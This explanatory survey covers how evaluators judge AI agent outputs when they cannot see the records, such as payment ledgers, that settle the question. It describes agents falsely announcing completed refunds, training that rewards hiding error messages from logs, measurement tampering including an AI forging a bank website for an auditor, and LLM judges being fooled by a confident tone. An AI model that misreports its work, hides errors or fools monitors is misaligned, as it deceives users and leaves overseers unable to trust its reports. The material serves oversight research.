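# Verifying AI outputs when the evaluator cannot see the records that settle them

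## When can an evaluator not check an AI system's output?

Companies now use language models as agents that read a request, call software tools to look up or change information, and report what they have done. A person or a second model then has to judge whether the work was right, but often cannot open the database, ledger or log that would settle the question.

An AI customer-service agent can tell a customer that a refund has been processed when the database has no record of one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and gives the example of an agent that announced a $686 refund to the customer's card. Advani counted false success in 36% of the failed runs on one customer-service benchmark.

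The evaluator is whoever judges whether the output is correct, in this case the passenger. The ground truth is whether the money went out. The payment ledger is the system of record. Its contents settle the question, and someone other than the evaluator holds it. The transcript is the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results from the agent's run. The environment state is what the ledger, the booking database and any other affected system contain once the agent has stopped. The passenger sees only the messages. A supervisor with the whole transcript can also see, for instance, whether the agent ever called the refund tool, but cannot see the ledger. Both work under partial observability, meaning that they see only some of what determines whether the agent's message is true.

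In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves the basic limit as a lemma. If two situations look the same to an evaluator, any verdict computed from what the evaluator perceives must be the same in both. For example, a passenger can receive the same message whether or not a refund was paid. If one such message in ten is false, a passenger who believes them all is wrong a tenth of the time, and reading more carefully can't lower that rate. A cleverer judge, the remedy most people would try first, helps only if it can tell apart cases that the first judge confused.

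### Four difficulties that are easy to confuse

The passenger cannot check the answer because she does not have access to the ledger. Anyone who did could settle her question in seconds.

A judge may also have all the material and fail to understand it, as when a layman checks a long proof. Much of the research on scalable oversight, the study of how weaker judges might supervise stronger AI systems, addresses this problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, studied both situations. In some tasks the judge had to answer a question about an article that only the AI systems arguing before it could read. In others, such as mathematics and logic questions, the judge and the AI systems had the same text and differed only in skill. Hearing two AI systems argue opposing sides helped judges who lacked the article, but results on the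 other tasks were mixed. So a finding about one kind of gap does not carry over to the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), for example, studied a gap in ability in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They deliberately gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers and picked judges who were less capable or less expert.

Sometimes the record does not exist yet. A payment company learns that a payment was fraudulent when a customer disputes it or an investigation ends. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how quickly this happened at the payments company Ant International. Of the fraud reports that had come in by late October for payments made in April and May 2026, 66% arrived within 30 days, 95% within 95 days and 99% within 135 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this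 interval the blind period, during which the evaluator cannot check the output against the true answer. Whether waiting helps depends on what determines which answers arrive. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), if neither the delay nor the selection of answers depends on the model's decision or on the true answer, an estimate from the available answers is merely out of date. Waiting does not help when the company blocks a payment, because nobody can later dispute it and the answer never arrives.

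Other questions, such as whether the agent's apology was gracious, have no record that could settle them. Researchers who train language models call such tasks non-verifiable. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) characterizes them by their subjective criteria and gives aesthetics and creativity as examples. The term can be confusing. A refund counts as verifiable in this sense because there is a definite fact to check against, even though the passenger cannot check it.

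It is also not always obvious which questions a record would settle. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague independently labelled 120 customer-service conversations, with access to the company's policy, the full transcripts and the database changes. They agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had complied with the policy. After they met to align their criteria, agreement on compliance rose to 74%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was still only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Access to more records would probably not have helped them agree.

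### How much of the record an evaluator gets

Access comes in degrees, and the same kind of work can sit at several of them.

| What the evaluator can do | Who is in this position |
|---|---|
| Read the record in full | A benchmark's grading program; a benefits office with tax data on earnings |
| Read it at a cost per case | A fraud investigator; a security analyst fetching the server log behind one alert |
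| Read what the AI system passes on | A supervisor, or a second model, with the agent's transcript |
| Get a yes or no from the record holder | A benefits office asking banks which accounts exceed a limit |
| Read nothing beyond the claim | The airline passenger |

The order reflects how much the evaluator sees, not how far the evaluator should trust it. A one-word reply from a bank can be more reliable evidence than a forty-page transcript, because the agent being evaluated produced the transcript.

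Agent tasks fall into most of the table's categories. A benchmark's grading program reads everything. But in a deployed service, as Im points out, nobody has written down the correct final state, so the operator has a model read the transcript. Even a transcript the evaluator can access may be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (2026) introduces the term "observability envelope" for what an evaluator can reliably see or infer. It puts some evaluations at millions or even billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while reviewers' time grows much more slowly.

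An evaluator can usually find out whether a payment was fraudulent, but only late, and intervening to check inconveniences honest customers. Han and colleagues explain that Ant International's system intervenes on only 0.5% of payments for this reason. For a security alert, an analyst inside the firm can normally fetch the server log, though this takes working time, whereas an outside contractor's model may get only the text of the alert.

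The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions says in a factsheet that it checks benefit claimants' earnings against data from the tax authority, but has relied on claimants' own reports for savings and time abroad. A 2025 Act adds an arrangement between these two, in which banks must search their own data for accounts that receive certain benefits and meet criteria the department sets, for instance a balance above £16,000, the usual savings limit for Universal Credit. Banks return the account details, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the criteria. They may not send transactions, and can face a penalty if they do.

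A bank can tell the department whether a balance is above £16,000, but the department still has to work out whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit. Sullivan's *Benefits and banks*, an August 2026 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, notes that a claimant may hold the money in trust for someone else, and that a flagged account may belong to a landlord who receives the rent directly.

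Privacy law keeps the evaluator out in this case, but there are other reasons an evaluator may lack access. Each additional person or model with a password to a payment ledger gives thieves another way to get in. The refund may also pass through a card processor whose records the airline itself cannot see. Even when none of these reasons applies, someone has to pay for each look-up.

### People, models and databases as judges

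Developers use evaluators' verdicts to train AI systems as well as to check them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two outputs, or two whole sequences of actions, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives preferred outputs higher scores, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual assumption that the person prefers sequence s to sequence s′ with probability σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))). Here G is the total value of a sequence, β measures how strongly differences in value affect the person's choice, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With β = 1 and a difference in value of 2, the person picks the better sequence 88% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, developers can recover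 G up to an added constant, which is enough to identify the best behaviour. But this result depends on the assumption that the person sees the sequences themselves. A passenger who clicks thumbs-up under "your refund has been processed" sees only the message, not whether the refund was processed.

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an output from the text it is given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C). The verdict ŷ depends on the item x, the supplied context C (such as a marking scheme or a reference answer), and what the model learned in training. The judge has no access to database records unless someone includes them in the text. An agentic judge can query the database before it gives a verdict.

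An LLM judge can be very consistent without being right. Im had one grade 2,160 customer-service transcripts twice. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with a check of the final database on only 56.2% of the transcripts. Lack of access does not explain all of the disagreement, because the transcripts included the agent's tool calls and results, some of them shortened. In 11 conversations, human labels confirmed that the agent had made a change the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, and still passed 10 when given the uncut transcripts, even though the evidence was in them.

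Im could measure this because benchmarks include a correct final state written in advance, which a deployed service lacks. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer whose request only one outcome can satisfy under the shop's or airline's rules. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, will settle for whichever saves more money, and wants to know both sums. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected one and looks for "54.04" and "41.64" in the agent's messages. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to 507 business cases, including insurance claims. For 30 of them, it adds a written criterion for the final reply, since a database cannot show everything a reply should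 contain.

The method has known flaws. Yao and colleagues themselves caution that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the rules but still passes. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), because it gets credit whenever the right response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. The expected answer can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that correctly calculated the total for a passenger's other flights as $708 but failed because the expected total, $1,628, included reservations the passenger had asked to cancel.

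### Counting the errors

Suppose the airline's agent sends 1,000 messages announcing a refund, and 50 of them are false, a base rate of 5%. A monitor flags 80 of the messages, and 40 of those are false.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 80, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of false messages that the monitor catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the remainder, 20%.
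- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, since a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 5 messages in 1,000 are false, and the monitor still catches the same share of false messages and wrongly flags the same share of true ones, it raises about 46 flags, of which 4 are right. Its precision drops from 50% to about 9%.

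Many monitors give each message a suspicion score instead of a flag. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen false message higher than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two false messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The false message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false messages are, which helps when comparing settings but makes it easy to read too much into the figure. On one of Ant International's payment businesses, Han and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 for a model whose average precision, roughly its precision averaged over the possible cut-offs, was 1.3%. Fraud there is so rare that even a good ranking puts many honest payments above most of the fraudulent ones.

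Calculating any of these figures requires ground truth, and some require much more of it than others. The airline can measure its monitor's precision by checking the ledger for the 80 flagged messages, but to measure recall exactly, it also has to check the ledger for the other 920, which are the look-ups the monitor was meant to avoid.

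## What does an AI system learn when its evaluator sees only part of the result?

When developers train an AI system on an evaluator's verdicts, the evaluator's blind spots affect how the system behaves. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People judged the hand from video and sometimes gave it good marks when it was only in front of the ball, because they mistook this for a grasp.

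Lang and colleagues modeled this kind of mistake mathematically. Their model uses the usual set-up for reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that the person choosing between two sequences does not see the sequences themselves.

### How a result looks and how it is

As an agent works, the affected systems pass through a sequence of states, s. A state is everything that is true of those systems at one moment, including the ledger's contents. The true return G(s) is the sum of the states' rewards, where a state's reward is its actual value to the evaluator.

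The evaluator sees only the observations O(s), such as a message or a log, and different sequences can produce the same observations. From these the evaluator forms a belief. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the evaluator gives to s′ being what really happened. The return as it looks to the evaluator is the average of the true returns under this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all sequences s′.

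Suppose a paid refund is worth 10 to the airline passenger and an unpaid one 0, and the passenger thinks any refund announcement has a 90% chance of being true. Then G_obs is 9 for every announcement, whether or not the refund was paid.

The evaluator now prefers s to s′ with probability σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′))). The developers' algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it uses the usual formula, with G in place of G_obs. Because σ gives a different probability for each number, the algorithm can calculate the difference in value between two sequences from how often the evaluator chose each one. But these are differences in G_obs, so with unlimited comparisons the algorithm learns G_obs plus a constant and uses it as G.

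Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest average score. J(π) is the average of G when the agent follows policy π, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs. The developers want a high J, but training optimises J_obs. Lang and colleagues show that the same happens with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

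### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A sequence can look better or worse than it is. Lang and colleagues measure each kind of mistake separately:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

For the passenger above, an unpaid refund has an overestimation error of 9, and a paid one has an underestimation error of 1. Averaging each type of error over everything a policy π does gives the policy's average overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), and average underestimation error, Ē⁻(π).

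A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to some reference policy, if the evaluator overrates it more (higher Ē⁺) and it looks better overall (higher J_obs). The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if the evaluator underrates it less (lower Ē⁻) but it is worth less (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

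Theorem 4.5, which applies these definitions to training, assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator chooses according to the formula above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for what it learned. Suppose a policy that is best by J is not best by J_obs, and training produces a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J. Then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the policy that is best by J.

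The proof is short. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Taking averages gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy and a lower J, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

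So the theorem does little more than classify failures. It rules out a third kind, but it doesn't show how large either of the two is, and it doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also the best.

### How much suspicion is enough?

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Success is worth 10 and failure −5. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes having errors hidden.

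If the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, either the agent stopped there or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let h be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). A failure that the agent leaves in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and looks it. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it as long as 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which simplifies to

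h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the AI gains by hiding errors until the evaluator is 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. With r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors are hidden.

The following values are for r = 1 and an installation that succeeds half the time.

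| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value at h = 50% | Apparent value at h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training picks the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. At 90% it picks the best policy.

High suspicion works only because trying to install CUDA was a good idea. If the installation succeeds one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. At 90% suspicion, the evaluator values stopping at −4.4 because it assumes that the agent has hidden something. Trying the installation with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. Training therefore favors an installation that will probably fail, because the logged errors show that the agent is hiding nothing.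 At low suspicion, training favors the same installation with the errors hidden. No level of suspicion makes training favor stopping after the drivers.

A second example involves needless logging. An agent installs Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no entry. The agent can switch on verbose logging to prove that the installation worked, but the evaluator would rather not read the long log this produces. Relative to stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with verbose logging 5 − r, where r is the penalty for the long log, and a failure −1. If r = 1 and the installation succeeds half the time, the quiet installation is worth 2 on average, the verbose one 1.5 and skipping NumPy 0.

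Let d be the probability the evaluator gives to a silent log meaning that NumPy is there. To the evaluator, skipping NumPy looks worth 5d, and the verbose installation looks worth 1.5 whatever d is. The agent therefore chooses the verbose installation when d is below 30%. Above 30%, it skips NumPy and relies on the evaluator believing that NumPy may be there. The quiet installation is actually the best of the three, but training never picks it because it looks worth 2.5d − 0.5, which is always less than 5d.

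In these examples the agent creates the problem that it hides or avoids. Lang and colleagues also describe an agent that has a bad start through no fault of its own, then gives up an available reward because collecting it would reveal the bad start.

### What feedback leaves open when developers know the evaluator's beliefs

The failures so far arise partly because the algorithm is wrongly designed as if the evaluator had seen everything. If developers knew exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, they could build those beliefs into the reward model. They could then treat the apparent value of a log as an average of the true returns of the sequences that could have produced it, and try to recover the true returns.

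However, different sets of true returns can give the same averages. By Theorem 5.2, a return function G̃ produces the same choices as the true G if and only if G̃ = G + G′ + c, where c is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. G′ must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation and, like every return in the model, must be a sum of rewards for individual states. (In linear algebra notation, G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the table of beliefs and Γ turns rewards into returns.) Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity, which more comparisons cannot shrink.

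In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their rewards, which is 10. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 0 for success with error messages left on and 20 for success with them switched off would fit the feedback equally well. A developer who inferred those rewards would train the agent to hide errors.

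In the NumPy example the ambiguity vanishes, even though the evaluator still cannot tell a quiet success from no attempt. The reason is that other logs fill in the missing value:

1. The evaluator can recognise an agent that does nothing, and an agent that tries NumPy without Python and fails. Comparing them gives the cost of a visible failure.
2. The evaluator can also recognise an agent that installs Python and then fails to install NumPy. Removing the cost of the failure gives the value of installing Python and stopping.
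3. The silent log's apparent value is a known mixture of that value and the value of a quiet success, so the value of a quiet success follows.

Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method on four cases, two from each example, with a simulated evaluator and r = 1. The corrected method found the best policy in three cases, while standard training found it in none. The corrected method failed in the CUDA case with even odds of success and 50% suspicion, where the policy it produced still hid errors. It found the best policy in the other CUDA case, but the theory leaves the answer open there, and Lang and colleagues attributed the result to luck. Only the two NumPy cases are therefore evidence that the method works for the reason the theory gives.

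Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs can also make the result worse. In one example with three actions, the evaluator can recognise the best action but can't tell the two poorer ones apart, so standard training chooses the best one. A reward model that correctly includes the evaluator's beliefs can fit the feedback perfectly and still rank one of the poorer actions first.

If the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But somebody still has to specify those beliefs, which differ from person to person, and nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer.

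Lang and Forré therefore replace whole histories with features, such as "the customer has the money". The true return multiplies how strongly each feature is present by how much the evaluator values it, then adds up the results. The apparent return instead uses how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if combinations of the evaluator's beliefs across different observations can reproduce every combination of features that can occur. This requires the evaluator to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes. If no passenger ever discovered that an announced refund was missing, the AI could not learn from feedback how much passengers mind.

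Knowing what the evaluator could plausibly care about can also help. In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. If developers assume that only pressing the button can earn a reward, and that turning or mirroring the grid does not change its value, the feedback determines the true return. Without the second assumption, it does not.

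For practical use, Lang and Forré propose having a language model supply the features. Developers would give the model what the evaluator saw and train a simple function on its internal representations to predict the evaluator's feedback. They would then apply the same function to the model's representations of the full record. Lang and Forré have not tested this, but they expect it to be easiest to set up when the evaluator lacks information that greater skill would not supply, as the passenger does. The method also requires a model that can read the full record, so it would suit an airline that is allowed to show its ledger to a model but not to the people giving feedback.

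### How far the assumptions hold

Real people do not choose according to a neat formula, but Lang and colleagues regard their choice rule as generous to the evaluator, and they show that no other rule would solve the problem in general. For example, an agent might be able to aim for outcome A, B or C, where C is the best, B and C look identical to evaluators, and aiming for C occasionally produces A instead. Training will not single out C, whatever the evaluators prefer. If they prefer the look that B and C share, training picks B, which produces that look every time. If they prefer A, training picks A.

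The model's more important assumption is that the evaluator's belief stays the same while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues also consider an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly, understands how the environment works and reasons perfectly from both. For that evaluator, J_obs equals J. If the airline's agent pays nine in ten of the refunds it announces, an ideal passenger values each announcement at nine tenths of a refund. If training pushes the agent to pay only half, the ideal passenger values each announcement at half a refund. One passenger in two would still be wrong about their own refund, but the average would be right, so the agent would gain nothing by lying.

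Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and a passenger has no way to know the policy. Still, it shows that the evaluator is missing the agent's current rate of false announcements, which it needs to get the average right. Occasional checks against the ledger could supply that rate, so the evaluator does not need to see the ledger every time.

The model also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that report their own results, such as a system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. This subject starts from the situation they exclude. In practice agents usually do report their own results, and the passenger can see only the report.

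The model extends to this case if the agent's message counts as part of the state. Suppose a paid refund is worth 10 to the passenger, an honest "I could not process this" is worth 0, and a false announcement is worth −5. A passenger who thinks an announcement has probability d of being true values it at 10d − 5(1 − d), which is above 0 whenever d is more than a third. Above that threshold, an agent whose refund has failed does better by announcing a refund than by admitting the failure. The false announcement also takes no more effort than a true one, whereas hiding an installation error required an extra command.

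These findings are theoretical, backed by experiments on very small simulated problems. Lang and Forré cite two results from real language models. Denison and colleagues (2024) observed a model altering a file without being detected by a simulated evaluator, which then judged a checklist to be complete. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on human feedback misled people about the quality of the models' answers and programs. But those people were short of time or expertise, so the study is weaker evidence about evaluators who cannot open the records.

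### Asking the system what it knows

An agent that issues refunds can often see the ledger even when the evaluator cannot, so an obvious idea is to get the information from the agent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem in their 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Latent knowledge here means what an AI system has worked out about the state of the world but does not necessarily report.

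Asking the system does not solve the problem, because the evaluator cannot check its answer either. If developers reward answers that the evaluator finds convincing, they are again training on G_obs. Researchers have therefore studied models' internal representations. Lang and Forré cite work showing that a simple function of these representations can sometimes predict whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the general problem as unsolved. Part of the difficulty is translation, since a model may not divide the world into the same concepts as a person.

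*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a test based on a version of this problem. An evaluator who cannot observe an outcome may rely on several indirect measurements of it. In measurement tampering, an AI system makes all the measurements look good without achieving the outcome. Roger and colleagues assume that developers have some trusted cases, which they understand well enough to rule out tampering, and many untrusted ones, for which they have only the measurements. The task is to separate the untrusted cases that really went well from those that only appear to have.

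One of their four datasets follows a scenario from the 2021 report, in which a diamond sits in a vault. Each case is a short Python program that puts a Diamond object in a list, then lets a "protector" and a "robber" run their own code. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one tampered case, the robber takes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains, so the hardness check passes, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always succeed.

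In another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target, and then predicted what an auditor would find by looking at a bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. In one story, the system decides to forge the bank's website and email the auditor a link to the fake.

To detect tampering, Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. A model that can predict a false reading may well represent internally that it is false. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal representations. The trusted cases alone are a poor guide because their measurements are good exactly when the outcome is good, so a probe can learn to detect either. On the profit stories, some detectors trained on trusted cases had an AUROC well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes above the real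 successes.

The most successful probe on those stories used untrusted cases in which the measurements disagreed, treating the disagreement as a sign of tampering that had only partly worked. It still performed far worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but none of the new techniques beat them on another dataset, where the task was to tell correct computer programs from wrong ones that had passed all their tests.

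These results are a poor guide to how well the approach would work on current systems. Roger and colleagues used models of at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and constructed the tampering themselves instead of training a system that discovered it. Still, the value of disagreement suggests that an evaluator who relies on indirect evidence does better with several sources that are hard to falsify together, because if a system falsifies only some of them, they will contradict each other.

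### When a well-meaning assistant withholds information

Training pushed the systems discussed so far towards looking good. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the person it helps. Only the person knows the goal, so the assistant has to learn it, and each may see things that the other cannot.

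The best assistant will sometimes go out of its way to reveal errors. Suppose it must install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person is better off doing nothing. If the assistant switches logging on, the person can run the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, whereas training on partial feedback can teach an agent to hide the same error. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information and the person responds to it in the best possible way, the two can always achieve the best result without the assistant withholding anything.

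"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" defines an action as interfering with observations if another available action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but told the person more. The paper identifies three situations in which even a perfectly loyal assistant may interfere in this way.

People can make fewer mistakes when they see fewer details. Suppose a command has two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, so the reader expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. Suppose also that the person chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, which makes mistakes more likely when the difference in value is smaller. With the summary, the person picks the better setting 98% of the time and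 gains 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person almost always picks correctly when the better setting is worth 7 but picks wrongly 27% of the time when it is worth 1. The average gain falls to 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

An assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person has to choose between two computers of the same type. The assistant will later have to choose between types for them, so it makes one computer appear to be a different type and learns from the person's choice which type they prefer. The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if the person can tell it their preference.

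The remaining reason an assistant might interfere with what a person sees is that it has private information and no better way to share it. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the other software. If it cannot send a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues simulated a similar trade-off, in which interfering conveyed the assistant's private information but destroyed other information the person could have used. They found that the more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere.

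If the person knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, the shortened list is more useful than the full one, because it shows which versions will work. More generally, a person who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even while the assistant is interfering. Someone who doesn't know the policy cannot tell whether the assistant shortened the list to help or to hide something.

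## How often do AI agents report work that the records contradict?

To count false reports, someone has to check them against the records. This is easiest on a benchmark, where researchers control the database. Advani took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents serve customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. When the benchmark checked the final state of the environment, 8,146 runs passed and 1,730 failed.

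Advani used search patterns to sort the failed runs by the agent's last message to the customer. The patterns matched phrases that announce a finished job, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot". Runs with only the first kind of phrase counted as false successes, runs with only the second kind as honest failures, and runs with both or neither as ambiguous. A human reader who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

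In the table, the last column divides false successes by all apparent successes, meaning false successes plus the runs that passed.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

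Advani reports false success as a share of failures, but an evaluator who cannot see the database doesn't know which runs failed. The airline passenger knows only that an agent has announced a refund, so she needs to know what share of such announcements are false. The whole benchmark had 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones, so about 7% of apparent successes were false.

This figure is approximate because it assumes that the agent announced success in every run that passed, and it leaves out the 361 ambiguous failures. If customers took all of those failures for successes, the share would rise to 11%. But the search patterns don't check whether the announced action took place. An agent that cancels a booking against the airline's rules can truthfully write that the booking "has been cancelled", and the run still counts as a false success because the database is in the wrong state.

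False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An AppWorld agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani excluded the two agent designs, out of four, that never wrote "fail", as well as runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (76%), the agent had declared success.

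Here too, the evaluator needs a different figure, the share of success declarations that were false. By Advani's counts, the two remaining designs declared success 2,014 times, and 71% of those declarations were false. The share is much higher than in customer service largely because these agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and completed few of the tasks. An agent that fails five of every six tasks and admits half of its failures still makes more false declarations of success than true ones.

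### Why LLM judges missed the false successes

Advani gave 295 of the customer-service runs to five LLM judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The best result at telling false successes from true ones was an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is guessing), which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved when Advani removed the agent's last message. With the message included, its AUROC was 0.58. Asking it to verify five criteria made no difference, and adding the benchmark's task specification, which lists the expected actions, raised the figure only to 0.63. The judge could see the agent's tool calls and compare them with that list, so lack of access does not explain the low score.

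The judges relied on the agent's tone. Advani compared their scores for runs where the agent failed but claimed success with their scores for runs where it failed and admitted it. Three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent admitted failing. They were right to treat an admission as evidence of failure, but they also mistook confident announcements for evidence of success, when agents made such announcements whether or not the work was done.

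On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agent's sequence of calls to the apps. All 200 runs had failed, half with a false declaration of success and half with an honest "fail". GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.54, after Advani told it that read-only calls cannot complete a task that requires a change. Advani concludes that the judges took long, complicated sequences as a sign of finished work. But an AUROC of 0.54 is weak evidence that judges cannot detect failure, because a perfect judge of task completion would have given every run the same verdict and scored 0.5.

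Judges did better in a different setting. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models tasks they could not complete as instructed, for instance because a file was missing, and similar ones they could. Two LLM judges separated false completion reports from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Some of the honest reports were admissions of failure, which a judge can recognise from the report alone. When an agent fails to open a file and then summarises it anyway, the failed attempt is in the transcript.

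### Classifiers that learned from the records

Advani's simple text classifiers did better than the judges on the same customer-service benchmark. They count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give less weight to those that are common across runs, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. The AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks absent from training and 0.94 when training and test runs could share tasks, so part of what the classifier learned was specific to particular tasks.

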